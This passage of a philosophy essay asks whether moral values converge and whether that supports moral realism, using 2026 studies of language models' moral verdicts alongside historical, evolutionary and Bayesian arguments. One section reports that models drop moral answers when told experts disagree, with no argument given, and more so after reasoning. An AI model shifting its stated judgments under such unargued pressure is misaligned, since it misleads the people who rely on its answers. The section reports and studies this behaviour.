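Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. Kirgis thinks the differences may come from the training each company does after a model has learned from text, though he can't confirm this from his data. If so, his findings and those of Mazeika and colleagues could both be right, because shared text could make more capable models more alike overall while each company's training pushed its own models in a particular direction. Neither process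 would involve the models working out their values by reasoning.

The distance from the American average is hard to interpret. The average comes from one survey in one country, and it may not match the values of any actual person. A realist could also say that the more capable models are moving away from people because they are getting closer to the truth, and the ratings provide no way to test this.

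### The same verdicts for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to judge 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions for testing AI systems, and to give their reasons. Three people judged each item, as did models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

Pairs of these three models agreed on the verdict 91.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88.1 per cent for pairs of people. Each model matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Judged only by their verdicts, the models seem to share human values about as well as humans do.

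Their reasons were less similar. For everyday wrongdoing and duties, people and models could choose one or more principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and being respectful. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both judges chose by the number that either chose. If one judge chooses avoiding harm and being honest, and the other chooses avoiding harm and being respectful, the overlap is one third.

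| Average overlap in principles | Everyday wrongdoing | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Between the three leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Between people and all models tested | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In one case, someone at a toll booth says he doesn't have to pay because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model's answer was that it was morally wrong. People also appealed to promise-keeping much more often than the models did when judging duties.

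Two people, or a person and a model, can therefore agree about one case and disagree about the next, like the two supporters of euthanasia who approved of the same doctor for different reasons. But the difference between people and models is not very large, since people's overlap with one another was also low. There were only five human judges, all with a broadly Central European background, so a wider group might have agreed less. Machidon and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

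### Do models respond to good moral reasons?

If models were discovering moral truths, one might expect it to be easier to talk them out of mistakes than into them. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this with nine models in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They asked each model factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked again with a note saying, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer.

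They calculated how often a model corrected a wrong answer when the note recommended the right one, and how often it abandoned a right answer when the note recommended a wrong one. They divided the first rate by the second and called the result compliance asymmetry. A value above 1 means the model follows good advice more readily than bad advice.

On factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 20.9 per cent of helpful corrections and 6.4 per cent of misleading ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions it accepted 15.3 and 13.1 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Across the nine models, the ratio averaged 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals. A few strong models raised the average for facts considerably, and three of the nine had factual ratios below 1. Models that knew more facts had higher ratios for facts, but not for morals.

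Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral advice from bad, but there is a simpler explanation for their result. They took their right answers from the ETHICS answer key, and before seeing any note the models matched it only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Suppose a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, and it changes 40 per cent of its answers when notes recommend the other option. It will then change 40 per cent of the answers that are wrong according to the key and 40 per cent of those that are right, so the ratio will be 1 however well the model reasons about morality.

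It is surprising that the models did no better than chance, because the models that Machidon and colleagues tested usually agreed with people on items from the same collection. The difference may be because those models were newer, and because the researchers had selected the items and collected new human answers. Something may also have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan rewrote the questions in a two-answer format. Until somebody checks this, the figure of 1.04 is weak evidence about moral judgment.

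Kim and Flanigan also found, in a result that doesn't depend on the answer key, that more reasoning made most of the nine models more likely to change their moral answers in response to a note containing no argument. With the strongest notes, the models changed about 37 per cent of their moral answers when the note recommended the other option, and about 51 per cent when they were told to reason briefly first. GPT-4o changed even more of its answers under pressure from supposed experts when it could reason at length. These models are weaker than today's best, which may be harder to sway.

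## What would show that values converge, and what would that prove?

If a language model changes its moral answer because a note mentions experts, it may end up agreeing with other models, but its new answer is no better supported than its old one. People also come to agree for many reasons, only some of which suggest that well-informed agents in general would share values. The best-known argument that people have come to agree for good reasons starts from history.

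### The argument from history

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith pointed out that people once disagreed bitterly about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and that moral argument helped end these disputes. He inferred that fully rational people would settle present disputes too. He also thought the best explanation of this history was that people were discovering moral truths. He has since given up his earlier argument for convergence, but others still defend the argument from history.

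Huemer (2016) gives a fuller version in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook on which people are moral equals, individuals have a dignity that others should respect, and needless violence and coercion are wrong. He thinks societies have been moving towards this outlook for centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent years. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by 2010, when his figures end. Slavery is now illegal in every country, though Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves.

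Huemer also explains how moral truth could produce this trend. In any society, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of its moral errors, though rarely all of them. These reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so they move their society a little way, and the next reformers start from there. For example, John Locke argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not for tolerating atheists. Once people had accepted religious toleration of this kind, it was easier to extend it to atheists.

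Huemer argues that slavery's injustice can explain why it ended, even though injustice can't itself cause anything, because we can explain an event by showing that it was likely. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people would probably come to think it unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think unjust. Most of the doubt is about whether moral beliefs do tend to become more accurate. Huemer supports this claim by saying that the ability that lets people do mathematics also lets them see some moral truths, which sceptics deny.

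### Agreement without good reasons

Sobel replies to Smith that much past agreement came from flawed arguments, or from arguments that people in power made to those who were in no position to object. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to their case. Most of those who came to agree already shared a moral vocabulary and an upbringing. If two neighbours both use "cruel" as a criticism, one may persuade the other that bear-baiting is cruel. This shows that argument can reveal agreement people already had, but not that it could persuade someone who has no such word.

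Hassan collects other examples of arational convergence. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their first reports differed widely, but became more alike when they had to describe the movement to the group. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule could escape a special tax by converting, and their descendants grew up believing in the new religion. Scandinavian nobles had similar reasons to become Christians, because Christians were rich and the Danes feared a German attack. (His "Convergence Thesis" about moral realism is a different claim from the convergence claim.)

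Pressure of this kind also affected Smith and Huemer's examples. Forethought points out that many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and that Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War, much as the Mormon Church gave up polygamy under pressure from the United States. If one powerful country persuaded or forced fifty others to abolish slavery, those countries did not each discover independently that slavery is wrong.

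Over the same centuries, slavery ended, women gained the vote, governments gave up torture and war came to seem less glorious. Huemer has a good reply to anyone who explains each change separately, for instance by suggesting that slavery ended because it didn't suit industrial economies. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had pushed all these attitudes in the same direction.

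A single cause could have pushed them all, however. Forethought suggests three candidates:

- One wave of liberal values spread across the world, and a different wave might have done so if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the war.
- Liberal societies do better economically under modern conditions.
- Countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform.

Hassan adds Nietzsche's theory that the weak promoted equality to protect themselves from the strong. If equality serves that purpose, we would expect people to keep finding new uses for it, first in voting, then in wages, then in marriage. Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument from history. That seems hasty, because an argument to the best explanation fails only if a rival explanation is about as good. The economic explanation may well be that good, but historians would have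 to show that it is.

The trend is also easy to exaggerate. We judge the past by our current values, so it is no surprise that values have moved towards them. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but Forethought mentions factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Slaves and women could protest and organise. If that did more than argument to change people's minds, we shouldn't expect the same progress for victims who can't protest, such as chickens. Much of the agreement also concerns peace, health and wealth, which help people with almost any final values. The value surveys show countries moving apart on personal freedom.

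The realist's best historical evidence is a narrower observation by David Brink, quoted by Hassan, that when people changed their minds about practices such as slavery after informed reflection, they nearly always came to disapprove. If pressure had caused all the agreement, we would expect some people to have come to approve again on reflection once the pressure ended. But those who changed their minds were all human, and many belonged to closely related cultures, so even this pattern is weak evidence about agents who start with very different values.

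### What explains agreement in science

If chemists in Lagos and Lima both find that pure alcohol boils at about 78°C at normal pressure, the obvious explanation for their agreement is that alcohol does boil at that temperature. But if two societies both condemn theft, we can explain their agreement by saying that societies that allow theft do badly, without assuming that theft is wrong.

This is why Bernard Williams thought that even complete agreement in ethics would be unlike agreement in science. He thought that only in science might the best explanation of why people agree be that the answer is true. Hassan notes that this thesis still needs an argument, and finds some support for it in J. L. Mackie. Scientists who disagree can usually agree on an experiment that would settle the matter. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, but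 they also disagree about how much these prove.

A realist can reply that physics used to be like this. Before the seventeenth century, people had confused theories of matter and no settled idea of what would count as evidence for them. There were still physical facts, and anyone could tell a rock from a glass of milk. Perhaps ethics is at that stage now, and agreeing that it is wrong to kill an innocent person is like being able to tell a rock from a glass of milk. Huemer makes a similar comparison. Ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but Egyptian astronomers now accept the same account of its origin as astronomers in Japan.

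This is a good reason not to treat present disagreement as proof that there are no moral facts. But it fits badly with the argument from history. European doctors agreed for centuries that disease came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. If ethics today is like medicine in 1300, moral agreement today may deserve no more trust than those doctors' agreement did. Physicists and doctors also gradually learned what would count against a theory, because predictions failed and patients died. It is hard to say what would similarly count against a theory of right and wrong.

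Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, doubts that agreement would be a sign of success in philosophy. She imagines two large, centuries-old communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everybody agrees about what we can know and how to live, and they argue only about details. In the other, no answer stays popular for long. Helton thinks something must be wrong with the first community, which seems more like a religious group. She suspects that if this impression is mistaken, it persists because we can't imagine methods good enough to settle such questions, in which case our own methods are hopeless. She would rather give up the idea that ideal philosophers would agree than accept that conclusion.

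Helton's philosophers may seem dogmatic partly because she doesn't say what convinced them. Mathematicians have agreed for more than two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody suspects them of dogmatism, because anyone can follow the proof. But if we need to know what convinced people before we can judge their agreement, then even if moral philosophers came to agree, that alone would not show that they had discovered anything.

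### Must somebody have made a mistake?

If two thermometers in the same bath read 30 and 40 degrees, at least one is faulty, but two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being at fault. The British philosopher Crispin Wright turned this difference into a test in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A subject has what he calls *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a cognitive fault on at least one side, such as missing evidence, bad reasoning or faulty perception. He makes exceptions for vague questions and for people who only differ in how much evidence they demand.

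Surveys can't show that morality passes this test, because the test covers every possible disagreement. Even if everyone alive laughed at the same jokes, comedy would still fail, because someone with a different sense of humour would not have made a mistake.

A realist could make morality pass the test by counting blindness to moral truth as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Tolhurst's suggestion that people might have a special ability to recognise moral truths. Two people could then share all their other beliefs, reason equally well and still differ in this ability. Tolhurst admits that a realist who says this has a lot left to explain. We can identify colour-blind people without first deciding what colour anything is, because they can't tell apart objects that other people independently sort the same way. Nobody has a similar test for moral blindness that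 doesn't start from a moral view.

Even if morality fails Wright's test, it may contain truths of a less demanding kind. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares truth with identity. What makes a claim true may vary from one subject to another, just as what makes this the same table as yesterday's differs from what makes two numbers the same. It makes no sense to suppose that a situation is funny if no human could ever see the joke, and Wright thinks many people would say much the same about moral qualities. In such subjects, he thinks, a claim can count as true if it has good support that would survive any amount of further information and scrutiny.

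If moral truth is like that, then agreement among people who had reflected for as long as they liked would be closely tied to what makes a moral claim true, rather than being evidence of some further fact. So convergence could give us a reason to call some moral claims true without proving moral realism as defined here.

If divergentism is correct, failing the test might not even rule out ordinary, non-relative truth. Davis (2015) says in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* that Wright once held divergentism but later gave it up for relativism, and Davis thinks this was a mistake.

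### Bees and brothers

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He argued that other intelligent social animals could acquire a moral sense, but not necessarily the same one as ours.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses the same idea to argue against realism. In nearly every culture, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return. They could have thought that a kindness is a reason to do harm. Street explains the pattern by natural selection, since animals that attacked their young left few descendants. She thinks selection favoured simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed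 its chicks or a chimpanzee's urge to help another that has groomed it, and that people don't inherit complete moral beliefs. Language and reflection came much later.

Street then asks how these pressures are related to the moral truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, our ending up with true moral beliefs would be a great coincidence, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tides. If they are related, presumably our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not caring for them is good, so assuming that it is good adds nothing to the explanation.

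Realists have answered both parts of Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma or the other, depending on whether a normative claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true. If it is true, evolution led us towards a truth by making us hate pain. If it is false, we are so badly wrong about value that scepticism is the right response anyway. On this view, the dilemma adds no new worry for realists.

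This may be enough to defend realism, but it doesn't make human agreement evidence for realism. Natural selection would have led people to agree about pain and their children whether or not they were right. Intelligent hive-bees would be a much better test. If they learned all the facts, reasoned carefully and came to think it wrong to kill their brothers, their evolution would not explain the change, and we would have to look for something both species had discovered.

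Huemer thinks liberal values already provide a test of this kind, because they often oppose what selection would favour, such as putting one's own group first. If liberal values had always helped people to reproduce, he argues, they would have spread sooner. If they never helped, selection can't explain them. If they began to help only recently, they have spread too fast for genes to be responsible. Racial segregation, for example, was legal in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and the change in attitudes to it was not caused by racists having fewer children.

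He is right that genes alone can't explain the change, but genes, culture and reasoning together might, without independent moral truths. Hassan quotes Peter Singer's suggestion that reason leads people from concern for their own group towards concern for everybody. A mother who minds her son's pain because of how it feels may find that she has no good reason to ignore the pain of a stranger's son. Her reasoning starts from an evolved affection. A bee who reasoned just as carefully from her own starting point might conclude that she ought to help other hives kill their brothers too.

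### How much is agreement worth as evidence?

We can put rough numbers on the difference between related and unrelated witnesses. Let *p* be how likely someone thinks it is, before looking, that there are moral truths which reasoners tend to find. Let *a* be the chance that the groups she looks at would agree if there are such truths, and *b* the chance that they would agree if there aren't. By Bayes' rule, once she learns that they do agree, her probability should be

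p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that moral truth guides people's values. She looks at ten neighbouring countries that share a religion and watch the same television. She thinks they would agree with probability 0.8 if moral truth were guiding them, and with probability 0.7 if they only shared a culture. Their agreement raises her confidence only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. Suppose instead that the groups had no contact and nothing in common that would make them agree, so that the probability of agreement without moral truth was 0.05. Their agreement would then raise her confidence to 0.8/0.85, or about 94 per cent.

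| Groups | Chance of agreement with moral truth | Chance without it | Her probability if they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared culture | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |
| Independent starts | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% | 17% |

Hassan quotes Huemer's complaint that anti-realists "can't have it both ways": if disagreement would be evidence against realism, then agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan denies that the two are symmetrical. Huemer is right about the direction, because if one result lowers a probability, the opposite result has to raise it. But the sizes of the two changes can be very different. In the table, when the groups share a culture, agreement adds about 3 percentage points and disagreement takes away 10.

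The figure of 94 per cent depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that isolated groups would probably find the moral truth if it existed. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on it, their agreement would raise her probability only to 67 per cent. The second is that they would be unlikely to agree for any other reason. Human societies that had never met would still share an evolutionary history. If this alone gave them a 60 per cent chance of agreeing that parents should look after their children, their agreement would raise her probability only to 57 per cent.

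### What a demonstration would need

Sobel says that Smith needs a string of cases in which people came to agree, did so for the right reasons and started from radically different cultures. These are the right conditions for a historical argument, but they leave out some of what it would take to support the convergence claim. A researcher who wanted to test it properly would have to

1. say which agents the claim covers, such as all humans, all evolved social beings or all possible reasoners;
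2. fix the procedure for informing them and helping them to reflect before seeing any results, and describe it without mentioning the values they are supposed to reach;
3. choose agents that start with very different values and have different origins;
4. prevent them from copying, rewarding or threatening one another;
5. ask what they want for its own sake, at a level of detail chosen beforehand;
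6. check that other reasonable procedures, such as presenting the arguments in a different order, lead to the same values; and
7. explain why they agree.

No existing evidence comes close to showing that more knowledge and intelligence make values converge. The abolition of slavery involved too much pressure to be attributed to greater knowledge alone. Language models may express similar values because they learn from much the same text. The voters who met in Texas were discussing policies rather than values.

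Historians could still improve the evidence about humans by looking for a society that abolished slavery before any foreign power asked it to, where owners who stood to lose money changed their minds and their private letters matched what they said in public. It wouldn't be enough to show that people kept their new view after the pressure ended, as most Mormons have.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose a researcher picked 300 agents at random from a population, put each through the procedure separately and found that all of them reached the same final values. If 1 per cent of the population would have ended up with different values, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She could be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the population would dissent, but she couldn't rule out dissenters altogether. And she can't pick at random from all possible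 minds. To show that all possible agents would converge, she would need an argument that no agent could meet the conditions and still dissent, which Gewirth tried to provide.

Meeting the first six conditions would strongly support the convergence claim for the population studied. Whether it also supported moral realism would depend on why the agents agreed. If Smith's recent account is right, ideal agents want to help one another because having that desire is part of being an ideal agent, and their agreement doesn't depend on any moral fact outside them. A realist would have to show that the agents agreed because they had recognised something true, and that this explains more than rival accounts do. The realist's case would be stronger if it predicted a result that nobody expected, such as the bees changing their values.

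### What would count against convergence

A single exception would refute the claim about all possible agents, but for weaker claims, such as one about most humans, the evidence would have to be a pattern. It would count against them if

- two groups that agreed on every relevant fact stayed just as far apart after long reflection,
- people reached different values depending on which arguments they heard first, and stayed there after hearing the rest,
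- agreement disappeared once people could dissent safely, or
- people who all endorsed "happiness" or "freedom" wanted different things as soon as they had to be specific.

Opinion polls and disagreement among philosophers count for less, because the people involved are far from ideal.

A defender of convergence can still say that the agents who disagree have made a mistake, and sometimes she will be right. But she has to identify the mistake by the standards she set at the start, for instance by pointing to a fact they didn't know or a step in their reasoning that doesn't follow.
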